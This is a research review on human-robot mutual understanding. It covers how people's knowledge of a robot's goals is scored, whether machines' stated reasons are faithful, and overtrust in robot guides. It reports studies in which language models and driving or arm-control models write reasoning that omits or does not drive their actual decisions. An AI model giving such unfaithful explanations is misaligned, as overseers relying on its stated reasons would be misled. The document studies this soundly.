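In his dissertation, *Communicative Learning*, Yuan (2022) explains that the commander has to infer the scouts' goal, check it against her mission, and choose replies that will correct any difference. Full explanations helped her infer the goal, and checking it was easy because the mission stayed on the screen. The extra understanding doesn't seem to have improved her replies, however, since the scouts learned about as much with brief explanations as with full ones.

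One possible reason is that players could choose from only eight replies. Suppose the mission gives devices a weight of 70%, and all three scouts propose to walk past one. A player who knows that the scouts give devices a weight of 10% will reject the proposals, but so will a player who knows only that the weight is too low. Researchers could test this explanation by letting players answer "more attention to devices, less to time". If full explanations then improved the scouts' learning more than brief ones did, the limited replies would explain the result. If not, a lack of attention would be the more likely explanation.

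The limits on communication also affect how far the results apply. The player could see her priorities as percentages, so with a text box she could have sent them to the scouts in the first round. The researchers deliberately ruled this out, arguing that real needs are often too varied to program in advance and that people and machines may represent values differently. That is reasonable for someone who can recognise a good plan but can't give weights, but an officer who can tell the robot to put safety at 70% doesn't need 16 rounds of accepting and rejecting.

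The scouts learned in all three groups, so the experiment can't show what learning adds to a robot that explains. It also doesn't show whether either kind of accuracy led to better missions. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, describes how the game displayed a score that weighted the four goals by the player's mission, but Yuan and colleagues leave the effect of alignment on task performance to future work. Scouts with a better estimate of the mission should choose paths that serve it better, although scouts with a rank correlation of 0.5 might still make many of the same choices as scouts at 0.2.

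### Other ways to test a person's knowledge

The sliders ask a player to report the scouts' weights. The four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed cover more than this, and each has its own score. The free description of how the robot decides and the selection of goals from a list, which includes some that the robot ignores, use the same formula:

$$\frac{\lvert (F_H \cup W_H) \cap (F_R \cup W_R) \rvert}{\lvert (F_H \cup W_H) \cup (F_R \cup W_R) \rvert}$$

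$F_R$ is the set of goals the robot uses, and $W_R$ is the set of statements about which of two goals has the greater weight. $F_H$ and $W_H$ are the person's versions of these sets. The score is the number of items that appear in both the robot's and the person's accounts, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

Suppose the warehouse robot considers damage and time, and puts time first. If the officer names both goals but thinks damage comes first, the two accounts share two of four items (the goals, but not the two conflicting orderings), and she scores 0.5. If she instead gets the order right but adds that the robot cares slightly about its battery, she has three correct items and three extra ones (battery, and the two comparisons that involve it), and again scores 0.5. The formula therefore gives the same score to a dangerous misunderstanding and a nearly harmless one. Her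 first mistake would lead her to expect the robot to choose the yard when it is about to enter the corridor, while the second might never affect a prediction.

In the test where the person picks the path that the robot would rate highest, her score is the proportion she gets right. Sanneman and Shah choose these questions to yield as much information as possible, which is the rule that the scouts' designers rejected for proposals. There is less objection to it here because a researcher who asks a hard question doesn't make the robot look indecisive. When the person demonstrates a path herself, her score is:

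$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

$R$ is the robot's reward function, $\xi^*$ is its best path and $\xi^H$ is the officer's path. A perfect demonstration scores 1, but the score for an imperfect one depends on where the reward scale starts. With a safety weight of 0.3, the robot gives the corridor a cost of 3.2 and the yard a cost of 5.9. If it starts with 10 points and subtracts the cost, an officer who wrongly demonstrates the yard scores 0.60. If it starts with 100 points, she scores 0.97 for the same mistake. If it counts only costs, as negative rewards, she scores 1.84, more than she would for the right answer. Comparing her path with both the best and the worst available paths would solve this problem, and with only two routes, the yard would then score 0.

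Sanneman and Shah add the four scores into an overall total, and also total the two goal scores and the two behaviour scores separately. The separate totals seem more useful, because goals and behaviour turned out to be distinct factors in the later analysis that McKinlay and colleagues describe. The scouting game's sliders cover only goals, and they are easier than Sanneman and Shah's list because they name only the four relevant goals. Asking a player which of three paths a scout was about to propose would have tested understanding of behaviour.

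The distinction applies to explanations too. Sanneman and Shah separate explanations that describe a robot's goals and weights from those that show what it would do, such as a demonstration of its best and worst paths. They predicted that descriptions would work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones, and that people would understand less when they had a second task. Their 2021 paper sets out an experiment to test these predictions but reports no results. By their classification, the proposals in the scouting game were demonstrations. All the players got these, and two of the groups also got descriptions, so the game can't show how well people would have done with descriptions alone.

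### Feeling informed

Asking people whether they understand a robot would be much easier, but their answers can be badly wrong. Gao tested this with 202 people recruited online, in an experiment about what a robot can reach rather than its goal. Participants watched a simulated robot make four movements, marked the positions they thought its hand could reach, and then cleared a table with it. Two of the four objects were out of the robot's reach, so participants who knew this could pick those up and leave the other two to the robot. Afterwards, participants rated how easy it was to tell where the robot could reach.

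The correlation between these ratings and participants' accuracy was only 0.109, so the ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. One way of choosing the movements earned higher ratings than another that taught people more. Accuracy correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.203, with how well the pair cleared the table. Knowing where a robot can reach is different from knowing its priorities, which may be even harder to judge because nobody can point to them on a table. The weak link between ratings and accuracy also casts doubt on the scouts' use of satisfaction ratings to choose explanations, although rating an explanation isn't quite the same as rating one's own understanding.

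People who design reward functions can differ in the help they need to understand them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) developed a score for how accurately a reward function captures someone's preferences. Participants in their user study judged reward functions alone, with the score, or with the score and pictures of the behaviour each function favoured. Of the participants, 91% said the added information improved their understanding and reduced mental effort, and 73% liked the version with pictures best. But three participants made no mistakes with the reward function alone, and worked faster that way than with the score and pictures. The percentages are consistent with 11 participants, so three would be a substantial minority. A robot could let people like these see its reward weights and skip the score and pictures.

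Tests of a robot's values can also help in designing tests of a person's knowledge. *Value Alignment Verification* points out that if a robot's reward is zero for everything, every course of action is equally good. Such a robot might do what a person wants, but it might as easily do something else. Similarly, if the officer believes that the robot has no preference between routes, seeing it enter the corridor won't prove her wrong, because a robot with no preference could do that too. A researcher should therefore ask her which routes the robot would refuse as well as which it would take, and include some pairs of routes where its choice would differ from her own.

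## Whether the reasons a machine gives are its real reasons

Players in the scouting game could learn the scouts' priorities from explanations only because the explanations were accurate. But a robot can give a sensible reason for a decision it made on other grounds. A fire officer who believes the stated reason will misunderstand the robot, and probably won't notice until it and the actual reason would lead to different actions.

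### Causes and justifications

Suppose the warehouse robot goes through the yard instead of the corridor and tells the officer that the corridor has a sagging ceiling. The ceiling justifies the decision, but it may not have caused it. The robot may avoid every narrow passage because it trained in open buildings. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually caused the decision.

We can test whether a machine's stated reason is its real one by changing the supposed cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the decision and the explanation change too. If a robot says it crossed the yard because the ceiling indoors was unsafe, but still crosses the yard after someone props up the ceiling, the ceiling probably wasn't its reason. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that changes lanes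 and cites a fallen tree, which should drive straight on if the tree is removed. They distinguish faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it describes how the car decides.

The change has to be large enough to alter the robot's choice. With a safety weight of 0.7, the corridor has a penalty of 4.8 and the yard 3.1. A partial repair that cuts the corridor's expected damage from 6 to 4 lowers its penalty only to 3.4, so the robot still takes the yard, even though it is weighing damage. It switches to the corridor only when expected damage there falls below about 3.6.

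Backup causes are harder to test. If the corridor is also full of smoke, and either danger would be enough to keep the robot out, then repairing only the ceiling or clearing only the smoke won't change its decision, even though both reasons are real. A changed decision is therefore good evidence that a cause was real, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that it wasn't.

An explanation can also leave out a cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so about 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the method works on any model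 that writes out its reasoning.

### Sentences filled in from a planner

The scouts' program fills its sentences with the numbers the planner uses. Raising the weight on time changes the sentence about the weights and, if the increase is large enough, the path. Full explanations are therefore faithful about the weights.

Brief explanations are a less reliable guide to a machine's real reasons. A scout may report that its path is fast when it is really heading for a device beside the path. If the researchers moved the device to a slower path, the scout would follow it there. The explanation would have been accurate without giving the cause of the scout's choice. Taking explanations from the planner's numbers keeps them true, but the program still has to pick the number that decided the choice.

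### Robots that write before they act

Many newer robots have no separate planner to take numbers from. A vision-language-action model is a network that receives camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning, which then becomes part of the input for the movement. The text could determine what the robot does, but the network still receives the images and the instruction, and may produce the movement without using the text.

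*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from driving models changed their planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a great deal. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. But *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) points out that this experiment compares models trained with and without reasoning. It doesn't show what a single model does with the text it has just written.

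Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the text of four finished models while the scene stayed the same. In some runs they deleted it. In others they replaced the decision with a different one, so that "nudge left" might become "nudge right". Any rewording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase produced:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

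Here $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For scale, they compared the result with the shift they got by blanking the cameras. They also checked, on unedited text, whether a car that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. Three of the models drove through the same set of real-world scenes:

| Model | Shift when the text is deleted | Shift when the decision is replaced | Path ends on the stated side |
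|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% of the camera effect | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Agreement between a machine's words and its behaviour is poor evidence that the words caused the behaviour. AutoVLA nearly always goes the way it announces, so a passenger would conclude that it explains itself well. But replacing the decision stated in its text moves its path less than half as far as deleting the text altogether. Its words and its path probably agree because both follow from something else, such as the driving instruction it receives. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to the content of its text, but the direction it announces predicts its path no better than chance.

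Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and action is weak, but their comparison with blanked cameras may understate it. Blanking the cameras removes almost everything a driver needs, whereas nudging left instead of right shouldn't move a car very far. In Alpamayo-1.5, replacing the decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres further than paraphrasing it did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. It would be better to compare the change in path with the change expected if the car followed the new text. Counting which side the path ends on is also crude, because a car that nudges left round a parked van on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

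In a reverse test, the researchers erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new explanation consistently left out the object, but the path didn't always match the manoeuvre that the explanation described. The explanation therefore responded to the change more reliably than the decision did.

Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons seem to be a better guide to when it will slow down than to which way it will steer. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a second program to push the model towards more accurate text, without altering the driving network. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after those statements nearly tripled. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The second program acted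 only on the text, so the change in text must have made the difference.

Explanations would be most useful for rare hazards, but the models did badly on these. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 driving scenes. Their own model, which they had rewarded for consistent reasoning, changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its text in 18.2%. It did both, and responded because of the hazard it had named, in only 7.6%. That was the best result of the four models tested, but it amounts to about five scenes, compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. None of the models had trained on generated images, and some may have failed to recognise the hazards.

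Rewarding consistency may make a model's explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning while choosing its action in some other way.

### Two verdicts on one robot arm

Experiments on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, appear to contradict each other. Karnik and colleagues examined every case in which the model's text included an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper moved the right way 9.0% of the time and the wrong way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise moved no more than 2 millimetres. Some of the cases with little or no movement may be a matter of timing, since the model writes new text every ten steps and may plan to grasp a pot that the arm hasn't reached yet. Timing is less likely to explain the movements in the wrong direction.

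They then replaced the text in 100 simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Still, nothing suggests that the arm needed its reasoning.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that a robot arm's written reasoning sometimes affects its actions. They chose ten tasks that share one scene, so the arm could identify the task only from words. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying the reasoning the arm would have written for the right instruction raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, though it remained 38.0 points below normal.

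The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, the arm still had the correct instruction, which acted as a backup cause, like the smoke in the corridor. In the second, only the reasoning named the right goal. How much the written reasons affect this arm's actions depends on what other information it has. In ordinary work it will usually have a good instruction and a clear view, so a person reading its reasons can't tell whether they affect what it does.

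*Fast ECoT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another robot model. The test cut off the reasoning after each step, made the robot act immediately, and compared its movement with the one it would have made after reasoning in full. Even with no reasoning, the two movements were fairly close. The paper attributes this to the underlying model having first learned to act without reasoning.

Engineers can give a robot's written plans more control over its movements. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot whose written plans were always correct on familiar tasks, but whose arm sometimes didn't carry them out, which caused most of its failures. They had the robot generate several possible movements, simulated the outcome of each, and used a second model to pick the one that best matched the plan. Success on familiar tasks improved by 8%. With this check, a different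 plan would lead to a different choice of movement, so the plan becomes a real cause of what the arm does. The check still doesn't explain why the robot chose that plan.

### Whether machines have reasons at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a machine's reasons or its theory of mind. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* that people who credit AI with such things are describing predictions of behaviour. In their view, human theory of mind grows out of bodily experience and is tied to motives, while a language model reproduces patterns in human writing. They want researchers to stop giving psychological tests to the machine alone and instead study how people and systems come to understand each other while working together.

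A related critique also applies to people. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the view of some psychologists and philosophers that people seldom need to infer hidden mental states, because they understand each other through direct perception and interaction.

We can test whether an explanation is faithful without settling whether the machine has a mind. The weight a scout gives to time helps to produce its path either way, and a player who knows that weight can better predict what the scout will do. "Reason" can also mean something that a being recognises as counting in favour of an act, and none of these experiments shows whether a robot has reasons in that sense.

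Yin and colleagues are right that a machine's test score is a poor guide to how it will work with a person, but testing the machine alone is still necessary. An officer could work happily for months with a robot whose text and movements both follow her instructions but have no effect on each other. Someone observing the pair wouldn't discover this until the text and movements stopped matching, perhaps in a fire. Researchers could discover it in a laboratory by editing the robot's text and checking whether its movements change.

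The sceptics' evidence includes *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested whether a robot could use a language model to predict how people will see its behaviour. One question was whether an observer would think it odd that the Fetch robot tucks in its arm before driving. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on plain descriptions of 20 such situations, but badly once the descriptions included irrelevant details or conflicting information about the observer's beliefs. In a matching demonstration, a real Fetch wore a label reading "Not a Legible robot" in print too small for the observer to read, so anyone tracking what the observer could see would disregard it. These were models from 2023, so the result doesn't show how current ones would do.

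*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reports a more favourable result. In its game, a simulated person walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. A good helper notices that a yellow door also blocks the way to the gem behind it, and brings both keys. On 20 such problems, agents built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants, though the agents had the advantage of seven worked examples while the people had two. The paper also cites a finding that people, too, fail altered versions of standard theory-of-mind tests. If so, failing when the wording changes doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

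*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares what language models can report about a partner's knowledge with what they do. The models controlled several agents in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, seven models averaged 45.0% on questions about what a partner knew but completed only about 5% of the tasks, and no model completed the same task in all three attempts. The gap is partly due to the design, because the researchers generated the hard set largely from tasks that such models had failed. On the standard set, two Gemini models scored higher on the tasks (39.2% and 42.5%) than on the questions (27.5% each). Judging a model by its answers about a partner can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the model will act.

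### People misreport their reasons too

The reasons people give aren't always their real reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining their own choices often work out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, without observing the real one.

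A robot that learns from the reasons people give can become far too confident if those reasons aren't their real ones. Suppose it considers an officer equally likely to be cautious, with a safety weight of 0.7, or hurried, with a weight of 0.3. She then tells it that she rejected the corridor for safety's sake. If the robot assumes that cautious officers give that reason 90% of the time and hurried ones 10%, it raises the probability that her weight is 0.7 to 90%. But if hurried officers actually give that reason 60% of the time because it sounds more responsible, the correct probability is only 60%.

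Ignoring her words and learning only from her choices, as the scouts do, wouldn't solve the problem. If she picked the yard because it came first on the screen, her choice is as misleading as her explanation. The robot can test her the way researchers test robots, by showing her similar pairs of routes in the opposite order and seeing whether her choice changes. This would be easy because the robot controls the display, and it would reveal an influence that she couldn't report.

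The officer may be mistaken about why she rejected the corridor this morning and still be right that she wants the robot to put safety first. The stockings experiment is evidence about how well people explain their choices, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what they want a robot to do. If the officer's choices keep conflicting with the priority she states, the robot should show her the conflict and ask whether to follow the priority or the choices, because neither is reliable enough for it to decide alone.

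## Whether mutual understanding produces trust

Suppose the fire officer and the warehouse robot understand each other. The robot's estimate of her safety weight is right, its explanations are faithful, and she knows its goal. She may still have good reason not to trust it, although many researchers expect mutual understanding to lead to trust. People also sometimes trust machines they don't understand.

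### What counts as trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An officer can trust a robot but leave it in the truck because it takes too long to start. She can also follow a robot she distrusts because she sees no other way out of a smoke-filled building. People usually rely on what they trust, but an experiment that records only whether they follow a robot can't show whether they trust it.

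A robot's trustworthiness consists of the properties that make trust in it well placed. Mazzola and colleagues include ability, reliability, safety, appearance and social behaviour. Appearance seems out of place, since a friendly face can make people trust a robot without making it safer.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds the robot's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

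A person's trust can match a robot's average reliability without matching its reliability in any particular building. Suppose the robot picks the route the officer would want 90% of the time in dry buildings and 50% of the time in flooded ones, and half of her buildings are flooded. If she expects it to be right 70% of the time everywhere, she is correct on average, but she will check it too often in dry buildings and too little in flooded ones. Lee and See call this a lack of specificity in trust.

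People who place a high level of trust in automation are not necessarily careless. Lee and See describe an experiment with automation that failed at a constant rate. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of the failures, while people who scored low noticed 18.7%. Researchers therefore have to measure the level of trust and its calibration separately.

### From shared aims to trust

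The argument that mutual understanding produces trust has three steps:

1. Someone who knows what a robot is aiming at can predict what it will do.
2. If she sees that its aims match her own, she will expect its actions to turn out well for her.
3. Expecting this when something could go wrong is trust.

The last step is close to Lee and See's definition, and their review also gives some support to the second. They say people base trust on three kinds of information about a machine: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its purpose is. Between people, purpose includes whether the other person means well and shares one's values. They report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on a good record. If this holds for robots, an officer who knows that the robot puts safety first should lose less trust after one odd route than one who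 knows only that the last ten routes went well. But the finding comes from research on close relationships between people, and a robot's weights may not affect people as a partner's motives do.

To predict the robot's route in the first step, the officer has to know its aims, work out what follows from them, and know what the robot believes about the building. The second step leaves out the robot's competence. A robot can weigh safety as the officer does and still lead people under a falling ceiling because its sensor is broken. If she takes this agreement as a sign that the robot is competent, understanding its aims will have made her trust it too much.

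A more basic objection is that understanding can reveal bad aims. If the officer believes that the robot's safety weight is 0.7 and then learns that it is 0.3, she should trust it less with the choice between the corridor and the yard, because it didn't deserve her earlier trust. Understanding should raise trust only when people have been underestimating the robot. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that understanding makes trust more accurate than as a claim that it increases trust.

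Someone who knows about a disagreement can even use it to decide which advice to trust. In the threat search, a person with a health weight of 0.7 wants the armoured robot's protection slightly more often than a robot adviser with a weight of 0.6 recommends it. If she knows this and both have the same information about the threat, she can follow every recommendation to use protection without checking it. She needs to check only the advice to go in without protection, which will be wrong for her when the chance of a threat is between 43% and 67%.

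Understanding can also make trust less necessary. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when a complete understanding of it is impractical. An officer who could work out a robot's every route in advance would have little need to trust it. Real robots are too complicated for that, so people who understand them better will usually still face some uncertainty and need some trust.

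### Following a robot without understanding it

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments that show how far people may follow a robot they know almost nothing about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot and in some cases made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before going to the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

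All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Further trials tested other failures, and in some an experimenter told the volunteers that the robot had broken down. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 3 left by the marked exit, and 2 waited with it.

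The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. But following it isn't quite the same as trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known that they weren't in real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Any of these would make the result weaker evidence of overtrust. The result would still show that people may follow a robot's directions in an apparent fire without knowing how it chose the exit.

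A reason can increase this kind of reliance without making the robot's advice any better. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran a similar emergency as an online simulation. The robot first led participants around some office cubicles in a figure of eight. When the alarm sounded, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. The researchers varied what the robot told them:

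| Robot's message | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Both exits were equally far away, so the robot's claim to know the closest one was no reason to prefer its exit to the crowd's. Significantly more people still followed the robot when it made this claim than when it only asked them to follow. Nayyar and colleagues also write in their abstract that even uninformative messages made people more likely to follow. However, the increases from 12% with no message to 22% and 25% were not statistically significant, as they acknowledge in their conclusions. The 12% also comes from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't assign people at random between silence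 and the four messages.

A longer explanation didn't help. When the robot also described the emergency, its knowledge of the exits and its use of a camera, 39% of participants followed it, compared with 42% when it gave only a single sentence about the closest exit. The long message added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. The experiment doesn't test mutual understanding, because the robot never explained how it weighed one goal against another, but it shows that people relying on a robot more after an explanation is poor evidence that they have understood anything.

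Many more people followed the robot in the real building than in the simulation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. For instance, in the simulation a crowd ran the other way and participants saw no smoke in front of them.

People also defer to robots outside emergencies. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which players could begin by taking a visible brick of the highest possible value. When a humanoid robot pointed to a brick they couldn't see, they took that one instead in about 30% of cases. The paper considers this a sign of overtrust, though it also suggests that players were being kind to the robot. The players took an unnecessary risk, but "overtrust" seems too strong, because the hidden brick was worth just as much as the visible one.

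Evidence of overtrust is clearer when the advice contains no information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when an artificial agent disagreed with them, although it did so at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and a more humanlike virtual robot earned only slightly more trust than the least humanlike one. Participants didn't need a lifelike partner or knowledge of its aims to trust its random advice.

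### Why the scouts' explanations didn't raise trust

In the scouting game, explanations improved both sides of mutual understanding. If mutual understanding reliably raised trust, players who got explanations should have trusted the scouts more.

Yuan and colleagues asked players how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to have a harmful outcome. They found no significant differences between the groups given full explanations, brief explanations and none. Yuan and colleagues suggest that trust depends on a robot's social intelligence as well as its performance, and that a short game may not have been enough to change how socially intelligent the scouts seemed. They also suggest that players may have trusted the scouts with or without explanations, because the scouts were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes and always reached their destination.

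The second reason is more convincing because it follows from what trust is. A player who knows that the scouts will arrive has little to lose, so she has little need for trust. She might be disappointed if they collect too many gold bricks and investigate too few devices, but only mildly. The explanation about social intelligence is harder to assess because neither of the two trust questions covered it.

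Explanations may also have made players' trust more accurate without changing its average. Players with full explanations could see that the scouts' priorities were still partly wrong. If explanations reassured some players and alarmed others, the average might not move. Suppose half of the scouts are good and half are poor. Players who give every scout a trust rating of 60 have the same average as players who give the good ones 80 and the poor ones 40, but only the second set of players can tell good scouts from poor ones. Yuan and colleagues compared average trust between groups, so their result doesn't rule this out. They could test whether trust followed the scouts' actual accuracy more closely among players who got explanations.

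On average, scouts without explanations ranked the player's priorities only slightly better than chance, but players didn't trust them significantly less than other players trusted much better-informed scouts. That trust would be reasonable if players were thinking only about whether the scouts would arrive safely, but poorly calibrated if they were thinking about whether the scouts would carry out the mission as intended.

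The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With 45 players in each group, it had about an even chance of missing a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. The result is therefore evidence only against a large effect of explanations on trust in a safe game.

### Robots that adopt a person's priorities

The two experiments by Bhat, Shi and colleagues had higher stakes, at least within the game. Students at the University of Michigan searched 40 sites in each of three missions, with a different robot adviser each time. They lost 5 points of health if they met a threat without protection, but using the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. The "non-learner" adviser assumed that the student shared its weights for health and time, the "non-adaptive learner" inferred the student's weights but kept using its own, and the "adaptive learner" adopted the student's. After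 every site, students rated their trust in the adviser on a slider.

In the experiment with 30 students, the robots had a good prior, based on earlier data from similar students, most of whom cared more about health than time. In the experiment with 24 students, the learning algorithm began with a uniform prior.

| | Good prior: non-learner | Good prior: non-adaptive learner | Good prior: adaptive learner | Uniform prior: non-learner | Uniform prior: non-adaptive learner | Uniform prior: adaptive learner |
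|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
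| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a good prior, adapting to the student made only one significant difference, which was that students intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that small changes in the adaptive learner's behaviour may have made it harder to predict. Klein and colleagues also warn that adaptable machines can be less predictable, but the researchers did not measure how well students could predict the robots. The difference could also be a false positive, because the researchers compared the three robots on seven measures. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30%.

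With a uniform prior, students trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either of the other two robots. They also followed more of its recommendations, felt less frustrated and reported a lower workload. They thought they had performed better with it, but their performance did not differ significantly between robots. Bhat, Shi and colleagues measured performance as the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each student had stated beforehand.

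Bhat and colleagues think performance stayed about the same because students had enough information to make their own decisions. Before each site, a drone scanned it and displayed the chance of a threat, so students could override bad advice. They rejected about 12 of the non-learner's 40 recommendations and only about 4 of the adaptive learner's. Better advice then saved them effort without changing much of what they did. (Their chapter reports the same 24 students, so it isn't a second confirmation of the result.)

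The non-adaptive learner matters most for the argument that understanding leads to trust. It inferred the student's weights but didn't act on them, and with a uniform prior students trusted it about as little as the robot that learned nothing. A robot that understands someone therefore doesn't earn their trust if it keeps giving advice that suits its own priorities. However, the students couldn't know that it understood them, because the researchers didn't tell them which kind of robot they were working with and none of the robots gave reasons for its advice. The experiments didn't include a robot that openly acknowledged the difference in priorities ("you care more about health than I do"), which might have done better or worse.

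The gain in trust is therefore evidence for the benefits of agreement. Bhat and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study by Natarajan and colleagues, in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adapting to their preferred driving style. However, a robot could earn trust simply by recommending what people would have done anyway, including their mistakes. In the threat search, students could see the scan and form their own opinion first, so they may have trusted the adaptive learner partly because it confirmed that opinion. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a person's values may not be best for the team's task, and suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none.

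### A model of trust that counts successes

The robots in these experiments used a mathematical model to track how much the person trusted them. It treats trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its average is

$$\text{average trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

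Each success adds a fixed amount $v^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a fixed amount $v^f$ to $\beta$. The starting values and both step sizes differ from person to person. A recommendation is a success if its actual outcome is at least as good, by the person's own weights, as the alternative's would have been.

Suppose $\alpha$ starts at 3 and $\beta$ at 2, so that average trust is 0.60, and both step sizes are 1. One success then raises trust to 4/6, or 0.67, and one failure lowers it to 3/6, or 0.50. With the simulation's loss of 10 units for either an unprotected threat or a deployment, the same event can raise one person's trust and lower another's:

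| Advice | Outcome | Person with a health weight of 0.7 | Person with a health weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use protection | Threat | Loses 3 instead of 7: trust rises to 0.67 | Loses 7 instead of 3: trust falls to 0.50 |
| Use protection | No threat | Loses 3 instead of 0: trust falls to 0.50 | Loses 7 instead of 0: trust falls to 0.50 |
| Go in without it | Threat | Loses 7 instead of 3: trust falls to 0.50 | Loses 3 instead of 7: trust rises to 0.67 |
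| Go in without it | No threat | Loses 0 instead of 3: trust rises to 0.67 | Loses 0 instead of 7: trust rises to 0.67 |

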